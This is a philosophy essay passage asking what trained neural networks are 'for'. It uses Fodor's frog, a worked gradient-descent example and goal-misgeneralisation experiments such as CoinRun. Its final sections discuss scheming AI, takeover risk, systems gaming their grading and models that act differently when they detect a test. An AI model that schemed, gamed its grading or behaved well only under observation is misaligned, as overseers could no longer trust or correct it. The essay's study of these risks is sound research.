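Indeterminacy is harmful exactly when the candidate descriptions lead to different verdicts on some case that arises. Goode and Griffiths called the frog's indeterminacy harmless because different sciences could use different descriptions, but that doesn't ensure that the verdicts will agree.

| Candidate descriptions | A case that could separate them | Does it arise, and do the verdicts differ? |
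|---|---|---|
| The frog detects flies, or flies and flying pigs | A flying pig | It never arises |
| The heart is for pumping, or for circulating blood | A patient bleeds badly | It arises, but the heart is healthy on both |
| The frog detects flies, or small dark moving things | A pellet | It arises wherever there are pellets, and the verdicts differ |
| The mouse's hearing detects hawks, or predators that are noisy in a certain band | A silent hawk | It arises after the mutation, and the verdicts differ |

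The third row shows that harm comes in degrees. If 10 of every 100 things that a frog snaps at are pellets, the two descriptions differ only on those 10. They would never differ in a pond with no pellets or other inedible specks, and no flies that sit still.

The same indeterminacy can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another, even if the animal stays the same. Before the hawks mutated, we would have judged the mice the same way whether they were listening for hawks or for a certain noise. Bergman could say that a mouse that ignores a silent hawk is right by one standard and wrong by another. This is accurate, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which standard to apply. The drinks company in Panama can solve the same kind of problem by deciding which coins it wants. The mice have no owner to decide for them, and past selection doesn't settle the question because their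 ancestors never met a silent hawk.

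## Does training a neural network count as selection?

Unlike the mice, a neural network has owners who can record every step of its training. If training is a kind of selection, that record might show what the network's parts are for, or it might leave the question open, as the frog's history does.

### How training changes a network

A neural network is a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a *weight*, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit, with about 150,000 connections, that turns a long list of facts about a loan applicant into a credit score. Its programmers have millions of old cases that human assessors scored. They give it one of these cases and measure how far its score is from the assessor's. *Gradient descent*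 then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect this error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. After many rounds, SmartCredit's scores come close to the assessors'.

Natural selection needs many animals, some of which leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent alters a single network. The only alternatives to that network are hypothetical ones with very slightly different weights.

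In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe training as a form of artificial selection. Arrangements of weights that reduce error tend to persist, much as useful traits do, and on their view an arrangement's function is its role in reducing error. The crucial difference they see from natural selection is that mutations are random and gradient descent's changes are not. They think this difference is irrelevant to functions, which seems right, since hearts would still be for pumping even if mutations had tended to be helpful.

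A more serious difference is that a network in training has no real rivals. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, classes gradient descent within a single training run as development, more like the growth of an embryo than the evolution of a species. Selection acts on whole models, when people copy and build on the successful ones and abandon the rest. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) also stresses that models have a history of selection as well as learning. But if only selection among models can confer functions, the first network of its kind has no functions, however long it is trained, just as the accidental lion's heart has none.

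### Being kept instead of being copied

On Garson's *generalised* account, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it caused the trait to be copied more, or kept longer, than its rivals in the same population. A trait can therefore have a function without being copied. Neurons have no offspring, for example, but some outlast others because of what they do. Similarly, an infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer cry does. If the infant keeps the piercing cry for that reason, the cry has the function of bringing its father.

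Garson refers to a population in order to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but hardness isn't *for* resisting erosion, and a rock that crumbles isn't malfunctioning. Garson first replied that members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting. His critics then imagined rocks grinding against each other in a tumbler. He now says that the members must be of the same type and must affect one another's prospects by using common resources, as animals do at a water hole but rocks in a tumbler don't.

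A single weight probably doesn't meet this definition. When gradient descent changes a weight from 0.1 to 0.3, the weight hasn't outlasted anything. The two values never exist at the same time, even if one treats them as competing for the same place.

The case for selection is stronger for *circuits*, groups of connections that together do one job. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first, the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. It then developed a general method, equivalent to adding positions round a circle, and lost the parts that had memorised answers. One set of parts had outlasted another because of what it did. Reducing error can't fully explain this, since the memorised answers were already perfect on the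 training data. But the training also penalised large weights, and the general method needed less weight to get the same answers. Circuits under such a penalty compete for something limited, which is close to what Garson requires.

Tendencies to give certain responses may qualify too. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber 2024) points out a formal link between evolution and *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries a response and becomes more likely to repeat it if it earns a reward. The chance of each response behaves like one type of animal's share of a population, and the reward behaves like fitness. Since the chances must add up to 100 per cent, one response can become more likely only if others become less likely. This process is very like the infant's cries and less like the training of SmartCredit, which is given the right answer whether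 or not it has tried anything similar.

A circuit in a neural network might also get its function without selection from a population. Brandon Conley, using a distinction of Millikan's, suggests that a brain connection can derive its function from the mechanism that shaped it, if evolution gave that mechanism the function of producing such connections. A circuit might similarly derive its function from the training program. But the program has its function because people wrote it for a purpose, so this would not help explain where people's own thoughts get their content. Nicholas Shea's theory is more permissive and counts any process that stabilises a disposition because of its results as a source of functions, including learning from feedback.

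A trained network behaves as it does partly because of how similar behaviour affected the error earlier in training. All these writers could accept this causal fact, and it matters more than whether training is called "selection". The selected-effects account derives functions from facts of this kind, but such facts did not settle the frog's function.

### What is a language model for?

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *pre-training*, gradient descent adjusts the model to predict the next token in a huge body of existing text. Many models then go through *fine-tuning*, in which human raters compare pairs of answers. A second network learns to predict which answers the raters prefer, and its scores guide further training.

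One could say that such a model is for multiplying numbers, predicting words, answering questions truthfully, pleasing raters or lowering error. Several of these form a chain like the one that leads from the antelope's haemoglobin to its health. The model pleases raters by answering questions, answers questions by predicting words, and predicts words by multiplying numbers. Under Garson's rule of the most immediate effect, the model's function would presumably be to multiply numbers.

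"Lowering error" is too general, as "enhancing fitness" was for the frog. It applies to every useful part of every trained network, so it can't distinguish a circuit for French grammar from one for adding numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein's formula therefore leaves most of a circuit's function unspecified, because we still have to say *how* the circuit lowers error.

"Predicting the next word" is a more informative description, but it can also be too general. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict words, so that description doesn't explain why the baseball model is bad at giving instructions for whisking an egg.

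They also argue that a thing's function can change if people develop it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers added colours and moulds. WD-40 was developed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has improved it for that purpose, so they say its function is still only to displace water. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because fine-tuning develops them for answering questions.

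This leaves open what makes an answer a success. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has predicted the most likely word but got the fact wrong. The table adds two imaginary cases and a column for the raters.

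| What the model does | For predicting words | For tracking facts | For pleasing raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says "Warsaw" after the move, and the raters haven't heard | Success | Failure | Success |
| It says that Canberra is Australia's capital, when most texts and raters say Sydney | Failure | Success | Failure |
| It gives an unusual, false answer that convinces the raters | Failure | Failure | Success |

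Williams uses Shea's theory to choose between the first two columns. Pre-training strengthens a tendency to produce probable words, and the error is no greater when a probable continuation is false. In fine-tuning, however, raters mark answers down for being false or inappropriate. So "Warsaw" is a success for a model that has had only pre-training, while a fine-tuned model may have the task of getting the facts right. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) likewise argues that fine-tuning helps give some models the historical relations to the world that meaning requires.

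The contrast between the two stages is useful, but the step from raters to facts needs more argument. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and only the second network's score directly changes the model. Truth, the raters' approval and the score are all part of one causal chain, and none of them is a by-product like the heart's thumping. Williams follows Shea in saying that frogs kept snapping because the things they caught were flies or food, not because they were small and black. But frogs would have missed large, pale flies, so size and colour were causes too. This reasoning therefore doesn't single out one cause for the frog, and it has the same problem with the fine-tuned model.

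SmartCredit has a simpler version of the problem. Its training rewarded agreement with human assessors, who were trying to judge how likely applicants were to repay. If the assessors were unfair to applicants from one district and SmartCredit repeats the unfairness, it matches the assessors but misjudges the applicants. Its training doesn't settle whether it was selected to match the assessors or to judge applicants correctly.

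### Words or the world

The chain of causes also makes it unclear what an inner state stands for. One that responds to "Warsaw" might stand for the city, or only for a word that occurs in certain sentences. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's to the lists of numbers that one algorithm uses to encode words, and concludes that these lists describe the contexts in which the words appear.

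Goldstein and Levinstein argue that tracking the world may be a good way to predict text, in reply to people who think language models deal only with words. One of their examples is a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could work out the position from the network's inner activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent per square. When the researchers altered that activity, the network's predictions changed to match the altered position. The network therefore seems to predict moves *by* keeping track of the board.

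Williams proposes a test that uses capital cities. A model might rely on an inner arrangement that matches the real pairs of countries and capitals, or on one that matches which names tend to occur together. The two patterns differ in places, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Experimenters could push the inner arrangement towards one pattern or the other and see which change improves the model's performance more.

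Chen and colleagues tried something similar in 2023. They shifted two models' inner states away from the true coordinates of cities, and the models became worse at saying which countries the cities were in. Williams notes that they didn't try the rival pattern. They also measured success by true answers. On Williams's view they should have used probable answers, because the models had only been pre-trained. This problem also affects the test itself, since we must decide what counts as success before we can find out which pattern explains it.

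Dalla Riva proves a result that shows how much next-word training can leave open. Let W be the state of the world, C the text so far, Y the next word and X the model's inner classification of W, which may lump several states together. The lowest average error that the model can reach is

H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next word that would remain even if one knew the state of the world. The second is the extra error from lumping states together. It is zero exactly when all the states in each lump give the same probabilities for the next word in practically all the training contexts. So merging two states adds no error if the difference between them never affects the training text, even if that difference matters later.

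The theorem describes an ideal predictor, not what gradient descent will reach. Dalla Riva adds that pressure towards simplicity tends to remove distinctions that reduce error only slightly. This is much like the case of the frog for which sharper eyesight was a greater disadvantage than the pellets were.

### Two perfect predictors

A very small network shows what happens when the data leave a choice open. It has two inputs, A and B, and its output is

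(weight of A × A) + (weight of B × B)

In the training data, the target always equals A, and B is always twice A, so either input alone is enough to predict the target perfectly.

In one example, A is 1, B is 2, the target is 1, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by that weight's input. In this example, it adds a tenth of that product at each step.

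| Step | Weight of A | Weight of B | Output | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

B's weight grows twice as fast because B is twice as large, and each unit of weight on B also adds twice as much to the output. At the end of training, A supplies 0.2 of the output and B supplies 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, although B was no better a predictor than A.

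Nothing in the data favours this result. The error is zero whenever

(weight of A) + 2 × (weight of B) = 1

so weights of 1 and 0 would do just as well, and so would 0 and 0.5. The learning rule, the starting point and the scale of the inputs made the choice. If somebody had recorded B in units four times as large, so that it was always half of A, the weights would have ended at 0.8 and 0.4, with A supplying 80 per cent. A rule that moved both weights by equal amounts would have given B two thirds of the output on the original scale. And if the weights had started at 1 and 0, they would never have moved.

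The training history does not seem to settle the function here. The weights on A and B both helped to reduce the error. B's weight was responsible for 80 per cent of the fall, but that figure depends on the units used, and it would be strange if a choice of units made tracking B the network's function.

The finished network also doesn't behave as if it were tracking just one of them. In a new case where A is 1 and B is 0, a network that tracked A would output 1, and one that tracked half of B would output 0. This network outputs 0.2. Its behaviour is definite, but it doesn't match either description of its task.

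More varied data would help. If the training had included that new case with a target of 1, only weights of 1 and 0 would have fitted all the examples, and gradient descent would have approached them. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) argues more generally that gradient descent gradually separates the circumstances that make a difference from those that don't, "given sufficient variation in the evidence". Networks are easier to deal with than frogs here because programmers can add examples and retrain them, although they first have to notice that A and B have always occurred together.

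### Letting the users decide

One might determine a network's functions from what people want from it instead of from its training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that an AI system has a *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. The function of a part of the system is then whatever the part does that helps the system do that thing.

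Engineers usually don't know what the parts of a network do, so one objection is that they can't have intended those parts to do anything in particular. The paper responds with the example of Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that lasted in the sea, and the minerals helped it last. The paper also argues that people who study the insides of networks mostly want to predict failures and make systems more useful, so they care more about present use than about training.

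On this view, WD-40 is for lubricating as soon as people use it as a lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues deny this. The view also makes a model's success depend on the user. If one person asks for fiction and another asks for facts, the same false sentence can succeed for the first and fail for the second. That seems acceptable for a tool, and it settles whether the model succeeds when it says "Warsaw" to somebody who wants to know the capital.

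The user's purpose is less helpful for working out what the model's inner states are for. A circuit may contribute to the answer by tracking cities, and it may track cities by tracking the words people use for them. Both contribute to what the user wants, so we can't tell from the user's purpose which of them the circuit is for. The small network's output of 0.2 is plainly wrong if its users wanted A, but to explain why it is 0.2 we still have to look at how the network was trained.

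## Which goal was a trained system selected to pursue?

The two-input network learned a mixture of the two tasks that fitted its training. A bigger network can learn just one task that fits its training and perform it skilfully in unfamiliar situations, and that task may not be the one its makers intended.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used reinforcement learning to train an *agent*, a network that chooses actions, to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that scores. A program generated many different levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route, but the coin was always at the right end, next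 to a wall.

The agent became good at reaching the coin. When the team then tried it on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the new levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The agent didn't seek out the coin, so this small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

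This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment to distinguish misgeneralisation from *goal misspecification*, in which developers give a system the wrong goal. CoinRun's scoring was correct, because an agent that missed the coin got no points.

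Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. Doing this in 2 per cent of levels made the agents much better at going for the coin, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Moving the coin in a few training levels helps for the same reason that pellets could have mattered to ancestral frogs. In the original levels, going for the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same points, so the points couldn't favour either. But it is hard to say in advance how much variety is enough. In a similar game, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that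 corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Was it going right or going to the wall?

"The end of the level" could mean the far right or the wall there. To find out which the agent was heading for, the team made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

However, the network had two outputs. The *actor* chose the moves, and the *critic* estimated how many points were still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been. In a test with 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference to the estimate. So neither output followed the coin. The actor went right, and the critic's estimate depended on something about the end of the level.

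The paper's formal definition includes a rule for inferring a goal from behaviour. For two possible goals, the rule amounts to

(new odds of "coin" against "right") = (old odds) × P(run | coin) / P(run | right)

where P(run | coin) is the probability that an agent with the goal of getting the coin would make the run we observed. In the training levels, both kinds of agent would make much the same runs, so the fraction is 1 and watching more of them teaches us nothing. Now suppose the coin is somewhere else. An agent that was just going right might miss it 45 per cent of the time, and an agent that wanted it only 5 per cent. Each miss then makes "right" nine times more likely relative to "coin", and two misses make it 81 times more likely.

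### Two goals that fit equally well

Later experiments also found agents competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute for it called for different behavior. In those levels, agents that did badly on the intended goal tended to do well on the substitute, although training had never rewarded it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training that fits two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one, but the proof doesn't establish which goal a particular agent will end up with.

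Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Its training had not made colour more important than shape.

Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach one kind of object in a small maze, such as a red cross, then retrained many of them with a different object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair.

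Their agents' choices usually depended more on shape than colour, the opposite of what happened with the gem. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. In the model that Brown and Young fitted to their results, training on red crosses raises the value of "cross" about twice as fast as the value of "red". Similarly, the two-input network divided the credit unequally because one of its inputs was on a larger scale.

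The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Scores given to the objects for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs set aside for checking. Goals from the first round of training often persisted after the second. Excluding near-ties, the fitted model correctly predicted the preferred object from an agent's training history in about 88 per cent of cases. But all the agents were the same kind of network playing the same game, and Brown and Young trained each one only once.

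In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), researchers at Anthropic reported a similar result with language models. They trained two models on different sets of documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other attributed them to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models on the same examples of cheese preferences. Each model generalised according to the value in its own documents, so the fine-tuning can't have determined which value the model would follow.

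Language models may also favour superficial features when they learn from examples in a prompt. In Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues' *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), the examples might show a user always choosing formally worded options that avoid harm over informally worded options that promote justice. The model then has to predict whether this user would choose an informal option that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. Nine models chose the option that matched the user's value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This isn't a case of selection, because the prompts didn't change the models' weights, but it is another reason not to assume that a system will generalise according to the description its users care about.

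### What was the coin agent selected to do?

Training strengthened the agent's habit of running right because the habit earned points through a chain of effects like the frog's. Running right took the agent to the end of the level, reaching the end got it the coin, and getting the coin earned points.

We can apply Sober's test by changing one thing about the levels at a time. Training would not have strengthened the habit of running right if the coin had given no points or had usually been on the left. But if the object at the end had been a banana that gave 10 points, running right would have earned just as many points. The object's point value and position were therefore causes, but it is doubtful whether its being a coin was one, just as it is doubtful whether the prey's being a fly was one in the frog's case.

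If the function is the most immediate effect, the agent was selected to move right, and it succeeds when it runs past the coin. This seems to match what it learned, but another of Langosco and colleagues' games suggests that the match is partly luck. In this game, an agent earned points by opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the team reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. By this rule, its function was to collect keys, which sounds right. But an agent that collected only the keys it needed would also have opened chests by collecting keys, so the rule would give it the same function although it behaves differently.

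On Millikan's theory, the state that drives the agent to the right stands for a coin in that direction, because there had to be a coin at the end for the agent's moves to succeed. Running past a moved coin is then a mistake, like snapping at a pellet. This is about as hard to believe as her verdict on the kimu, since the agent runs past the thing it is supposed to be looking for. But the agent's behaviour doesn't refute the theory, because an agent that wanted the coin and wrongly took it to be at the far right would also run past it. The calculation with the odds ignored this possibility.

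Neander's theory is about perceptual signals, not goals, so it applies most naturally to the critic. The critic's estimate hardly responded to the coin, so it can't stand for the coin. It presumably stands for the wall or some other visible feature of the end of the level. If so, a high estimate beside a wall with no coin is correct.

The program that built the levels kept the coin, the wall and the points together, so on Martínez's view the signal would stand for something like "the end of a standard level", with the coin included. A wall without a coin would then be like the cardboard orange that fooled Democritus. Artiga's rule might pick out the coin instead, because being a coin explains why the object is worth points and its position doesn't. The agent makes a mistake on either view.

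Bergman could say that the agent is right by one standard and wrong by another. Papineau would probably doubt that the agent has beliefs and desires, since the same information doesn't seem to serve different desires. Dennett's approach is more helpful here than it was for the frog, because the agent has makers who wanted it to get the coin.

| Proposal | What the agent's running is for | It runs past a moved coin to the wall | It misses the coin and runs through the wall |
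|---|---|---|---|
| Most immediate effect | Moving right | Success | Success |
| Detectable feature | Reaching the wall | Success | Failure |
| Benefit | Reaching the coin | Failure | Failure |
| Natural kind | Reaching the end of a standard level, with its coin | Failure | Failure |
| Makers' purpose | Reaching the coin | Failure | Failure |
| No single answer | All of these | Success by some standards | Success by one standard |

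The second row extends Neander's theory from the critic to the whole agent, and she might not accept that extension. People could agree on exactly what the agent does and still disagree about every row.

### Fodor's frog and scheming AI

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) used Fodor's frog in an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed a "counting argument" for expecting scheming. According to this argument, an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training so that it could pursue the goal later, while relatively few goals would lead it to behave well without such a plan. Since more goals could lead to scheming, training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

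Belrose and Pope reply that a similar argument would show that networks can't learn arithmetic. In one of their examples, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of 100 million. Almost all functions that get those 992 right get most of the others wrong, but networks learn to add anyway.

Belrose and Pope also reject *goal realism*, the view that an AI's goals are more basic than its behaviour and explain it. They think an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people may find it convenient to sum these up as a goal. In their view, goal realism misled Fodor into attacking Darwinism, because he assumed there must be an exact fact about what frogs aim at. They follow Rosenberg in denying that any goals have such precise contents. Evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter,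 and these systems will be "aimed at the right things" in every way that matters in practice.

Sober's reply to Fodor doesn't require giving up so much, since it is compatible with thinking that goals are real. In practice, though, we don't always know which situations are likely. The coin agent behaved well in the kinds of levels it had trained on, and the mice heard hawks well enough until some hawks became silent. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which of an AI's habits will matter most in unfamiliar situations.

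They also say in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. If so, an agent that goes for coins and an agent that goes right have different goals even while they behave identically, because they would behave differently if somebody moved the coin. On their view, then, which goal an agent has depends on what it would do in situations that haven't arisen.

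### The replies

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, agreed that Belrose and Pope had refuted a common version of the counting argument but thought there was a better one. Networks generalise because training favours compact solutions over long lists of answers. A general ability to search for ways of achieving goals might also be compact, since it could replace many separate habits. Wentworth admitted nobody could yet define this ability rigorously, and doubted it would be a compact solution in current networks.

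Wentworth thought that Belrose and Pope's view of goals was probably mostly true of language models but false of people. He argued that even if goals can be explained in terms of something simpler, it could be a mechanism inside the system rather than the system's behaviour. Belrose and Pope had argued that training a whole network at once is unlikely to produce a separate part for goals, but Wentworth pointed out that evolution shaped whole organisms at once and still produced distinct parts. He agreed that selection only has to produce good behaviour in likely situations, but thought this point left out most of what a reply to Fodor needs.

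One of the essay's authors responded that focusing on behaviour makes more sense for AI than for people, because some training methods directly make certain actions more likely and others less. This is true, but those are actions in training situations. We could know that training made the coin agent more likely to run right in thousands of levels and still not know what it would do when the coin moved.

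Carlsmith defended a looser version of the counting argument with the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing else, you can reasonably think he may well have gone to a Chinese one. You then learn that Bob recently went golfing, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting would have misled you about that outing, but the outing is little evidence of what he likes to eat. Similarly, the fact that networks learn to add doesn't show that they won't scheme, unless we know what sort of solution training tends to produce and that schemers aren't of that sort.

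Carlsmith also thought that goals often explain behaviour in a straightforward way. If you buy a ticket to New York because you want to go there, your idea of going there is part of the reason you bought it. He is surely right, and an AI that planned in the same way would really have a goal. But he agreed that scheming would be a stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in a weak sense. One of the essay's authors later said that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

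In later comments on the essay, one reader thought the coin experiment counted against the pessimists, because an agent trained with a few moved coins learned to go for the coin when it could have learned some bizarre rule that happened to fit those levels. Another reader answered that a schemer would do well in training whatever its goal was, so doing well there doesn't rule out scheming. That reader accepted that the coin agent was far too simple to scheme.

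*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a puzzle about circles to explain the trouble with counting possible goals. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and you draw a straight line at random between two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose its two ends at random, 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random, and 1/2 by a third method. The proportion of possible goals that are dangerous similarly depends on how we list the goals, so the post recommends studying the process that selects them.

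In a discussion below the post, its author compared this with biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the genomes that would produce something as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but selection can still make legs common. This is a good answer to arguments that rely on counting alone, though it gives us no reason to expect training to favour the goals we want. We need to know what training tends to produce, and Brown and Young's experiments are a small start on finding out.

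### Scoring well instead of helping

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover, he means that AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the important decisions, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. Part of the worry, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026), is that training rewards systems for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

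The coin agent could score only by getting the coin, whereas Christiano is worried about systems that can score well without doing what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

If helpful answers always scored well in training and unhelpful ones always scored badly, the training history would fit both "helping" and "scoring well". But if training sometimes rewarded unhelpful answers that scored well and never rewarded helpful ones that scored badly, the score made the difference. By Sober's test, training then selected for scoring well and not for helping.

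A system selected for high scores isn't necessarily trying to get a high score. Polar bears' coats spread because they enhanced fitness, but bears don't aim at fitness. A system might score well because it tends to flatter people or to sound confident. These would be bad habits, but they seem less dangerous than a plan to take control of the grading.

Christiano seems to disagree sharply with Belrose and Pope about the danger. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge by itself at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their estimate covers only scheming, and an AI might take over without having pretended to be on our side during training. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano said that better grading would help with the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control a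 superintelligence.

### Selection, mechanism and behaviour

Someone who asks which goal a system was selected to pursue may want to know what training selected for, what mechanism the system has now, or what it will do in a new situation. Each of these questions calls for different evidence.

To find out what training selected for, we should look at the training record, which shows what situations the system encountered, how it behaved and what earned a reward. Researchers can also change one thing and train again, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in some levels. We can use the record to explain why the coin agent's habit of running right became stronger, but not to single out one of the habit's effects as the agent's goal. Tests on the finished agent can't single one out either, because moving the coin after training doesn't change what happened during training.

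The best evidence about a network's present mechanism comes from examining its internal states. Researchers can see what those states respond to, or alter them and see how the network's behaviour changes, as they did with the network that predicted Othello moves. The training record is not enough to identify the mechanism, because the coin agent's actor and critic came out of the same training but responded to different things. A mechanism can also change after training. If somebody damaged the coin agent's network so that the agent stood still, the mechanism would change but the training history would not.

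We can often find out what a system will do by testing it in new situations, and we can make a reasonable guess from how similar systems have behaved. Researchers discovered that the coin agent would run through the wall without having to settle what it was selected for. Brown and Young's model predicts choices from training histories without assigning a function to anything.

Tests are less informative when a system can recognise them. Christiano said in one of the lectures that AI systems can become aware of being tested and are already adjusting their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The coin agent presumably couldn't do this. But if a more capable system behaves well in every test it recognises, it may behave well in general or only when it thinks someone is testing it. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish these possibilities.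 We would need a test that the system doesn't recognise, or evidence from inside the network.
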